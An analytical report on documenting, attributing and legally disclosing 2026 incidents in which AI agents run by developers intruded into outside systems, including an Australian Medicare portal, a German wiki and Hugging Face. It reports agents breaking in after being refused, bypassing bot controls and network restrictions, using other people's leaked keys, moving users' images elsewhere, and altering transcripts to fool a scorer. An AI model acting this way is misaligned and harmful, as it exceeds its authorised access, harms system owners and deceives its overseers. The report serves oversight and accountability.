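A single yes or no on whether an intrusion succeeded can mislead readers, because parts of the same attempt often have different outcomes. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a firewall blocked the agents' attempts, and they then fetched a public file from a pre-production server, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). The exploit failed, but the agents got around the site's bot controls. No private data leaked in the incident the researchers saw.

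Researchers should report gaps in the record next to the findings they limit. For example, a researcher who reports that urlquery.net's public scans contain no evidence of success should add that agents tried on 14 June to register an account there that would have let them keep scans private.

Researchers should state their confidence in each claim separately, because they can be certain about an event and unsure who caused it. Cable and colleagues report attack payloads in 13 of 899 archived requests to Library and Archives Canada. They don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI, though they note that the tactics match earlier activity they have linked to the company. Their evidence for the Education Department also includes more than 10,000 requests with a tag beginning with "oai", 99.6% of which matched one question in a public Google benchmark for web searches. This is strong evidence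 of what the agents were trying to answer but weaker evidence of who ran them, because anyone can use a public benchmark or add a tag.

Rival explanations deserve the same care. The preliminary Amap report had to allow for a customer renting Tencent's servers and for a misleading proxy name, according to Exame. In most cases, the activity could also come from a person with a scanning tool, a security test the owner commissioned, or other researchers' agents. The owner can often rule out a commissioned test with one email.

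Researchers should remove access keys, personal data and working attack code from the public version of the report, and note what kind of material they removed. They can give the affected organisation the full record. They should also include a dated list of changes and keep earlier versions available. The Swarmchasers' scan totals changed between their two reports, and a sentence explaining why would have saved readers from guessing.

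Suppose a weather archive publishes its access log, and a researcher finds five suspicious lines in it. The data here is invented, and the addresses come from ranges reserved for documentation. The last two columns give the server's status code and the size of its response in bytes. A code of 200 means the server answered normally, 403 means it refused the request, and 500 means it ran into an error.

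```
Time (UTC), 3 March 2026   Address         Request                       Code   Bytes
14:02:11                   203.0.113.24    /rainfall?station=118         200    48211
14:02:19                   203.0.113.24    /rainfall?station=118&y=1931  403      612
14:03:02                   203.0.113.24    /rainfall?station=[probe 1]   403      612
14:03:40                   203.0.113.24    /rainfall?station=[probe 2]   500      655
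14:05:27                   198.51.100.7    /staging/rainfall_1931.csv    200    90344
```

The report could read as follows.

> This is version 1.0, dated 9 March 2026, and its source is the archive's public access log, downloaded on 4 March at 09:10 UTC. The appendix gives the hash of the unedited file. On 3 March a visitor asked for 1931 rainfall figures, was refused, and sent two inputs of a kind used to attack databases (high confidence). The log does not include the content of the responses, but they were about the size of an error page, so both inputs probably failed (moderate confidence). A second address then downloaded a 1931 rainfall file from a staging folder (high confidence). It is not known whether the archive meant this folder to be open. The same operator probably controlled both addresses, since the download came 107 seconds after the second input and concerned the same data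 (moderate confidence), but an unrelated visitor could also have found the file. An AI agent may have made these requests (low confidence), but so may a person with a scanning tool or a security test commissioned by the archive. Both addresses belong to companies that rent servers to the public, and this report names no operator or model. The public version omits the text of both inputs. The archive received the full record on 4 March and closed the folder on 5 March. Both hosting companies received the addresses and times on 4 March, and neither has replied. Readers can send corrections to the address below. Every change will appear here with its date, and earlier versions will remain available.

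If the archive replied that it had commissioned no test, version 1.1 should drop a commissioned test as an explanation. Confidence that an AI agent was responsible should rise only slightly, because the log would still be consistent with a person using a scanning tool. A hundred more requests, each changing method after a failure, would raise it much more.

### The researcher's legal exposure

The legal risk depends mostly on whether the researcher only reads records or also sends requests to the affected system. Reading a public archive's stored copy of a page sends nothing to the original site. Repeating an agent's probe to see whether it works is a new access attempt, made deliberately by a person. A researcher in doubt should ask the system's owner to run the test. Laws vary by country, so anyone planning to do more than read records should get legal advice first.

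In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse data they were allowed to see. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. This reduces the risk of prosecution, but it doesn't stop a company from suing under the same law.

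Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly seek unauthorised access to a computer, even if no damage follows. Parliament passed it without a public-interest defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding some protection. That month Portugal exempted some good-faith security research from punishment, provided researchers meet conditions such as promptly reporting what they find.

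A site's terms of service may forbid bulk downloads of pages that anyone can read. In LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, a US appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public pages probably did not break the computer-fraud law, but a lower court later held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Researchers who want tens of thousands of scan reports are therefore safer asking the scanning service for them. The service may also have private records that it can check.

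Using credentials found in traces is the easiest way to turn an investigation into an intrusion. Agents querying Amap found a key in another company's public code and used it to retrieve real data. The researchers could not tell whose account had been billed, according to TechRadar. Anyone who tested that key would have repeated what the agents did, possibly at the same company's expense. The right response is to tell the key's owner, who can cancel it, and to publish only enough characters for the owner to recognise it.

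This applies even when the data behind a key is harmless. The agents that looked up FBI crime figures used other people's keys to a public service. A source quoted by Fortune said almost anyone could have obtained such a key, but that does not make it acceptable to use someone else's.

Logs can also contain personal data. Under European data-protection law, this can include a network address if the holder has realistic means of linking it to someone. A rented server's address usually reveals little about any individual, but the address of a wiki moderator's home connection may identify the moderator. A researcher needs a lawful basis for handling such data, often a legitimate interest, and should keep only what the investigation requires. Publishing a redacted copy, as collusion.wiki does, also lets readers avoid the original site, whose public log would record their own addresses.

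A researcher who gives an unredacted log to a commercial hosted model sends the personal data and keys in the log to another company. If that company is the suspected operator, it also sees the evidence early. Researchers can avoid most of this by redacting the log first or by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

In Hunt.io's first case, the attackers had left source code taken from their victims in an open directory. Holding a copy of such material carries risks, even when it is publicly accessible. It is safer to record the file names and hashes, save only what is needed to identify the victims, and ask a CERT for advice on the rest.

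The legal risks of talking to agents are less familiar. The Swarmchasers' hidden text offered help with fetching data. If researchers fetched data that a site had blocked an agent from getting, they could be assisting the access attempt they meant to document. Asking an agent for its instructions might also reveal its operator's confidential information. The law on both points seems unsettled, so it makes sense to involve a lawyer before setting up an inbox for agents.

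### Safe harbour and reports from third parties

A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face legal action. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research or suspend researchers' accounts for it. The promise about accounts matters because testing a model's safeguards often means breaking the rules that ordinary users must follow.

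OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that protect good-faith security research on their own systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that other companies can adopt. Only some of these protections cover a model's behaviour as well as conventional security flaws.

Some reporting schemes also restrict publication. In *OpenAI – vulnerability responsible disclosure*, a software developer writing as requilence describes reporting a flaw to OpenAI by email and getting only an automatic reply. The developer avoided the company's bug bounty, claiming its terms would have permanently prevented publication, even after a fix. This is one person's account of the terms, but it is worth reading any scheme's terms before submitting evidence through it.

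A developer's safe harbour offers little protection to researchers who study agents from outside. It covers tests of the developer's own products, while these researchers read wikis, scanning services or affected organisations' logs. OpenAI can't authorise anyone to probe an Australian government server, and its promise would not bind the server's owner. A law like Portugal's can protect researchers in more of these cases because it doesn't depend on each company's consent. Website owners can also help by stating what researchers may do with their public records.

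A second proposal fits these incidents better. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws, programmes at developers to receive them, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone it concerns. The paper mainly addresses flaws that affect several companies' models, but the same centre could forward a single intrusion report to the affected organisation, the operator and the services the agents had used. It could also find the operator when the researcher could not.

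The standard form would need changes. Flaw reports normally require steps to reproduce the problem. An outsider can't provide these for an agent whose task and model are unknown, and shouldn't repeat an attack on someone's server to try to work them out. The form would have to accept saved records instead, along with a statement on whether the agents were still active. It should also allow "unknown" in the model field, because a volunteer who must name a company to file a report will be tempted to guess.

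## What developers must report, and what they have reported

California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to a government body, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with deaths and catastrophes in mind, but most of the 2026 intrusions injured nobody. Whether a developer must report such an intrusion therefore depends on how each law defines an incident. The June breach of an Australian Medicare portal is a good test of these definitions because the agent opened non-public files but did no known physical harm.

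### Reportable incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), their developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changing or copying them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury
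- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify, but only on that scale. An intrusion that hurts nobody and causes less damage than this could meet only the deception definition, which covers a model deceiving its developer but not an agent deceiving a website's owner.

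The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

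Members of the public can report incidents to the same Office, but it is only required to review reports from developers. An outside researcher would have to explain why an incident qualifies. Under the deception definition, the researcher would have to show that a model misled its own developer, and public traces rarely contain evidence of that.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A first violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each.

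The two states' reporting periods also begin at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished an internal inquiry. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes most of that gap. Its 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying the inquiry would not extend the deadline.

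### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them. Under Recital 115, they should do so "without undue delay", reporting to the European Commission and national authorities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned this into specific commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined.

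The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment must be reported within 15 days. The period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for the two-day category. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

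The five-day category is the only one in these three sets of rules that covers intrusions themselves, whether or not anyone is hurt. It includes both cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. But the word "serious" is open to interpretation, and a developer could argue that a breach exposing a few internal files doesn't qualify.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the code also requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and to give third parties a clear way to report them. Signatories should therefore not ignore a published report like the one on the German wiki, even if the researchers never contacted them.

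It is less clear whether the European rules cover unreleased models. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that testing counts. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite that exception to argue that it did not have to report an intrusion by an unreleased model. This matters because an unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

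### The Medicare intrusion

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the clearest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June.

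The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent had been refused certain information before it broke in.

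OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

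The period from 18 June (the US date) to 10 September (the Australian date) is 84 days, or 83 if both dates are Australian. About 54 of those 83 days passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach, and 29 passed after it. OpenAI therefore knew of the breach for at least 29 days, and the team may have found it some days earlier.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner. He concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

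Under the European code, a developer that lacks some of the facts already reports the rest and records what is missing. Some checking before a report is still reasonable, since a false alarm would waste an agency's time. But the first email needed to include only which server the agent had entered, when and how. OpenAI could probably have supplied most of that soon after its security team wrote up the incident.

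Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The official account has changed since the first announcement. In September Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The released documents also describe the failed attempt on the Institute, which Cable and colleagues had found in public scan records before Marles spoke. Governments that depend on a developer for the facts should treat their own first public statements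 as provisional.

### Whether each law would have required a report

Suppose that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and that each rule had applied to it.

| Rule | Does it cover the breach? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, even if it had been in force | 15 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
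| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | European Commission and national authorities |

The incident doesn't meet California's definitions because nobody died or was injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion. The agent got around controls, but they belonged to the Australian government, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The incident wouldn't meet the definitions in New York's law either, because they are the same.

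The EU code is the most likely to cover the breach, since a model got into a government server without permission. OpenAI could still argue that the breach was not serious, that the Act does not cover the model, or that an intrusion in Australia does not concern the EU. The last argument seems the weakest, because the reports are meant to warn regulators about a model that OpenAI might also offer in Europe.

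The Hugging Face attack comes closer to California's deception definition. Some agents altered their own transcripts to fool a scorer they believed was checking them. The benchmark tested their ability to exploit software, not their willingness to deceive. However, OpenAI could argue that a benchmark's scorer is not one of its controls. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to measure. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because such a report would be confidential.

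Even if a reporting rule had covered the Medicare breach, it would have shortened the delay by only 14 to 26 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to find and record the breach, so a report sent on the last permitted day would have come 57 days after the intrusion under New York's deadline, 59 under the EU's and 69 under California's. The actual notice came after 83 days. Faster detection could have saved considerably more time than faster reporting.

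None of these reports would have gone to Services Australia. California may forward reports to the federal government or to state agencies, and New York may forward them to other governmental entities. The agency would have had to rely on California, New York or EU officials to pass the warning on, which no rule requires them to do.

### Duties of the organisation that an agent enters

Most breach-notification laws require whoever holds the data to report a breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. India requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. In Australia, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data has 30 days to assess it.

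These periods start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. If it never notices an agent's intrusion, it has nothing to report and breaks no rule. When the organisation has not detected the intrusion itself, the period usually starts when the developer notifies it, so a late notice also delays notice to the regulator and anyone whose data the agent read.

It can be hard to determine when an organisation became aware of a breach. Services Australia received OpenAI's email on 10 September, read it on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. European data-protection regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. By that test, the reporting period would probably have started close to 15 September. Even so, an organisation should not leave a warning unread to gain time, because an intruder may still be using the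 weakness.

The 30-day assessment probably did not apply to the Medicare portal, which held aggregate statistics and no patient records. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that national auditors found Services Australia had met the 30-day deadline for only 27% of confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025. Quick notice from a developer will help little if the recipient takes months to act on it.

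### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

No reporting law clearly covered the German wiki incident either. The dispute over it is mainly about what OpenAI knew in June. Visitors from addresses registered to the company began reading the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day. The public learned of the agents' activity from Von Arx and her colleagues on 4 September, 75 days after those first visits.

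The visits do not show how many people at OpenAI knew, whether the visitors understood that agents were sharing ways around network restrictions, or whether they told senior staff. One engineer at a company can see the relevant facts without its executives learning of them. This makes little difference to the wiki's owner, because a single employee could have sent a warning.

OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an inquiry. Outsiders can't check that denial because it depends on internal conversations. To settle it, an investigator would need OpenAI's messages from June and July and interviews with the staff who visited the site.

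The August investigation did not help, because the dates OpenAI had set for it began after the wiki's busiest week. The company gave an unrelated reason for those dates, so it may not have been trying to hide the wiki. But by August some of its staff had probably known about the wiki for more than a month, and the company could have mentioned it to METR or widened the dates.

The accusation about the lawyers also shows why it matters when a legal deadline starts. If a company could delay its duty to report by not asking questions, its lawyers would have a reason to advise against asking. New York's reasonable-belief test removes much of that reason, but only for incidents that meet the law's narrow definitions. The wiki activity probably would not have met them, because nobody was hurt and, although the agents got past OpenAI's network restrictions, evading a restriction is not necessarily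 deception.

Employees who object to such a decision have some legal protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. It protects disclosures to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but it doesn't mention journalists. An employee who believed OpenAI should have disclosed the wiki would struggle to qualify, because a developer doesn't violate the law by keeping quiet about an incident it isn't required to report.

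Three House Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI asking for a complete inventory of their models' attempts to access outside systems. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that they set a deadline of 2 October. An inventory would be more useful than answers about one incident because Congress could compare what the companies had found with what they had published. But three members of the minority party can't compel the companies to provide one.

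### How long each case took

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected organisation told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | First successful edit on 24 May | Probably by 21 June; OpenAI's own date unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | Agents read files on its servers from 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July; it already knew of the intrusion | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
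| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July; exact date unknown | Two of three organisations at first; dates unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Google's test | May, according to one weak source | Unknown | Unknown | September |

The date of Google's incident needs confirmation because it comes from a passing mention in the Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* dates Anthropic's earliest incident to April.

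Only two cases have dates good enough to measure how long a developer waited after learning what its agents had done. OpenAI took about a day to acknowledge the Hugging Face attack and at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to the police by the time OpenAI identified its agents, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Services Australia case. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the concern that companies disclose incidents faster when outsiders already know about them.

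OpenAI may have dealt with the Hugging Face attack first because it was large and urgent, while the Medicare breach was one finding in a review of billions of runs. That would justify a longer wait for a full technical account, but a short warning to an agency takes only a few minutes to send.

The other four cases took much longer to become public than the Hugging Face case. The Medicare portal case took 97 days, the wiki case took 103, and Anthropic's earliest incident took between 91 and 120. Google's took at least three months if the May date is right.

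Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its cases and the number of runs it had searched, because readers could see how it had looked for them. Readers could more easily judge how promptly it acted if it had also given the date it identified each intrusion. A developer could include all four dates in the table in its incident reports without revealing anything about how its models work.

### Voluntary reports in India

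On 15 October, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory that relied heavily on developers' own reports. It said AI companies had voluntarily disclosed multiple incidents in which models under research or evaluation had entered live Indian systems. According to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, the agents used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions to read business records, including personal data.

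None of the affected organisations had detected the access, partly because of how CERT-In learned of the cases. An organisation that had noticed an intrusion might have reported it as an ordinary hack, without knowing that an AI company's agent was responsible. The advisory is therefore good evidence that such intrusions can go unnoticed, but not of how often they do.

CERT-In also described criminals using AI tools against Indian targets, which it found through its own investigations.

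The advisory names neither the companies nor the victims. Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* reports that the advisory also gives no figure for the scale of the breaches, though government bodies were among those affected. Confidentiality may have encouraged companies to come forward, and it spares the victims further attacks. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing the advisory with the incidents developers have already published, so some of the Indian cases may already be publicly known.

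CERT-In recommends that developers promptly notify both it and the affected organisation whenever an agent touches a real system. This would have covered the Medicare breach because it applies regardless of the amount of harm. Notifying the organisation also alerts the people who can check its logs. However, the recommendation sets no deadline, and India's six-hour rule applies to the Indian organisation, not the foreign developer.

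CERT-In also advises organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, long enough to cover every measured delay in the table.

### Proposed rules in Washington and Canberra

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. The bill would require developers of designated models to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to alert Congress within 48 hours.

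Moran's bill would require reports of models that try to evade human oversight, which might cover agents that falsify their transcripts, and of capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. An agent that broke into a statistics portal to answer a question does not clearly fit either description. The bill is broader than California's law because it does not require death or injury, but it may still leave out the most common kind of intrusion in 2026.

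Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It is unclear whether Trahan has also introduced a bill on incident disclosure. On 15 September, she and nine other representatives from both parties wrote to the House leadership, urging it to take up AI legislation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* quotes their warning against relying on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". The House was about to begin a recess lasting until after the November elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

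Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed holding developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or had reason to know, were capable of it. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says the liability would be criminal as well as civil. This would give companies a strong reason to secure their tests, but it would also make voluntary disclosure riskier, because each report to a victim would be evidence that the company knew what its agents could do. A liability law would work better alongside a duty to report, so that a company could not reduce its legal risk by staying silent.

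Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Officials could use that power only for incidents they knew about, so it too would depend on prompt reports.

Australia may act sooner. Its government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents at the time of the October hearing, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. By December the government was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare case suggests that a reporting rule should cover any unauthorised access to non-public data or functions, whether or not it causes harm, and should require developers to tell both the affected organisation and a regulator.

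The main objection to such a broad rule is that it would produce too many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic together could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, and a regulator that received a separate report on each one within days might miss the few that mattered. Lawmakers could reduce the load by letting developers report failed probes in a monthly batch, while still requiring quick individual notice when an agent got in. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by October, and a national agency could handle that many notices.

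A duty to report also works only if developers look for incidents. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, two days of searching cost more than the maximum fine for one violation in California. A company that cared only about the fine would save money by not searching. Lawmakers could require developers to keep their agents' transcripts and network logs for a fixed period and search them regularly, with penalties large enough that skipping the search would cost more than doing it.

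## Estimating what outside monitoring misses

Even a developer searching its own records can take months to find an incident. By mid-August, OpenAI's review had identified activity on four Australian government sites. The company did not discover until 29 September that agents had also reached non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government site in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. That site was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI notified. Outsiders have far fewer records to search and no complete list of incidents to check their findings against.

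### Why the known cases are not a sample

Outsiders learn of an agent run only if the agent leaves a trace they can read, somebody keeps the record and somebody thinks to look there, so the runs they know about are not a random sample. On the German wiki, the software saved old edits, the agents wrote openly about their work, and Von Arx and her colleagues happened to be looking for wikis of that kind. An agent that did the same things through a private account would be missing from every public count.

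Careless agents, such as those with "OAI" in their names, are easier to find. An agent that used an ordinary name and left after a single message would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI attributes the number of governments and universities among the affected organisations partly to research agents' preference for authoritative public sources, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Agents with other tasks may leave traces in places nobody has searched. Most searches also looked for agents resembling OpenAI's, so the large number of OpenAI cases is poor evidence that its agents misbehave more than other companies' do.

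Some incidents leave no evidence that an outsider would recognise. OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepts that transferring the images was not a proper use of that data. Anyone who found one of these images online would have had no obvious way to tell where it came from.

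Outsiders can't calculate a rate from the known cases because they don't know how many runs there were. OpenAI has described its review as covering "billions" of runs, which is too vague to use as a denominator. The number of organisations it has notified doesn't show how many runs were involved, since one notice can concern a single run or thousands. Evaluators can calculate rates for their own tests, but these vary widely. AISI's rate in July, about 8% of runs, was more than 800 times Irregular's, so neither is a sensible estimate for agents in general.

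### Checking outside findings against later disclosures

In late September and early October, outside researchers and officials gave three accounts of agents' activity in Australia. Cable and colleagues saw failed attempts to hack a health-statistics site, Majid and colleagues reported successful access to staging environments, and the government announced that an agent had broken into an official portal. These accounts concern three systems belonging to two agencies, though they could be mistaken for conflicting accounts of one attack.

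| System | Owner | Date in June | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data dashboards | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 | A firewall blocked the agents' attempts |
| Pre-production server | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 | Agents fetched a public file |
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Services Australia | 19, Australian time | An agent ran commands, read non-public files and wrote files |

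The two research teams probably saw the same access to the pre-production server. Cable and colleagues found "no evidence of exploitation", while Majid and colleagues found "successful access". Both can be right, because the server seems to have supplied the file without the agents having to exploit a flaw. This is consistent with OpenAI's later account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that attempts to bypass the Institute's access controls had failed and that the downloaded material appeared to be public.

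The Medicare break-in was a separate event. Cable and colleagues thought their finding likely overlapped with the prime minister's announcement, and he did name the Institute among the other organisations whose sites might be affected. But neither team's main findings include the system the agent broke into.

The dates also suggest that the public scans missed an attempt on the Institute. Information Age describes a failed attempt there before the agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, while the attempts that Cable and colleagues found came on 20 and 21 June. Unless one of the records has the wrong date, agents targeted the Institute on at least two occasions, which could easily be mistaken for one.

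The outsiders' reports have held up well. According to a New York Times report relayed by Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), OpenAI confirmed all three incidents that Transluce identified, including the attempt on the University of New Mexico, which the researchers had not directly linked to OpenAI's known agents. The outsiders' coverage was much less complete. Of the six Australian government sites that received notices, only the Institute's features in either team's main findings, and the known consequences there were among the mildest. Six sites are too few for a reliable percentage, and neither team set out to survey Australian government systems.

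Later disclosures are an imperfect standard because they also change. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In a statement on 28 September, as reported by IT-Online, OpenAI included credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or the two texts may refer to different kinds of credentials. The same statement describes agents using an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. Marles had earlier called that contact normal.

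### A capture-recapture estimate

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, could in principle estimate how many agent sessions (each a single run by one agent) nobody has found.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one search of public records finds 400 sessions and another finds 250, with 50 in both. The second search found 50 of the first search's 400 sessions, or one in eight. If it also found one in eight of all sessions, its 250 finds imply a total of 2,000. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number of sessions each search finds and $m$ for the number in both, the estimated total is

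$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{400\times 250}{50}=2{,}000$$

The two searches found 600 different sessions (400 + 250 − 50), which leaves 1,400 of the estimated 2,000 unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small-sample bias, gives a total of about 1,970, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,530 to 2,420.

That interval assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a session found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is probably false for AI agents, because an agent that posts hundreds of messages under an odd name is easy for anyone to find. In the following invented population, a third of the sessions are conspicuous, and the searches produce the same three counts as before.

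| Type of session | Total | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1,250 | 300 (24%) | 200 (16%) | 48 |
| Quiet | 2,500 | 100 (4%) | 50 (2%) | 2 |
| All | 3,750 | 400 | 250 | 50 |

Here 3,150 sessions remain unseen, more than twice the estimated 1,400. Nearly all of the overlap comes from conspicuous sessions, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were. If researchers could sort the sessions into the two types, they could apply the formula to each type and get the right totals. But the estimate for quiet sessions would depend on only two matches, and with only one, it would double to 5,000. Sorting also wouldn't help count sessions that neither search could find, such as those that used only private scans.

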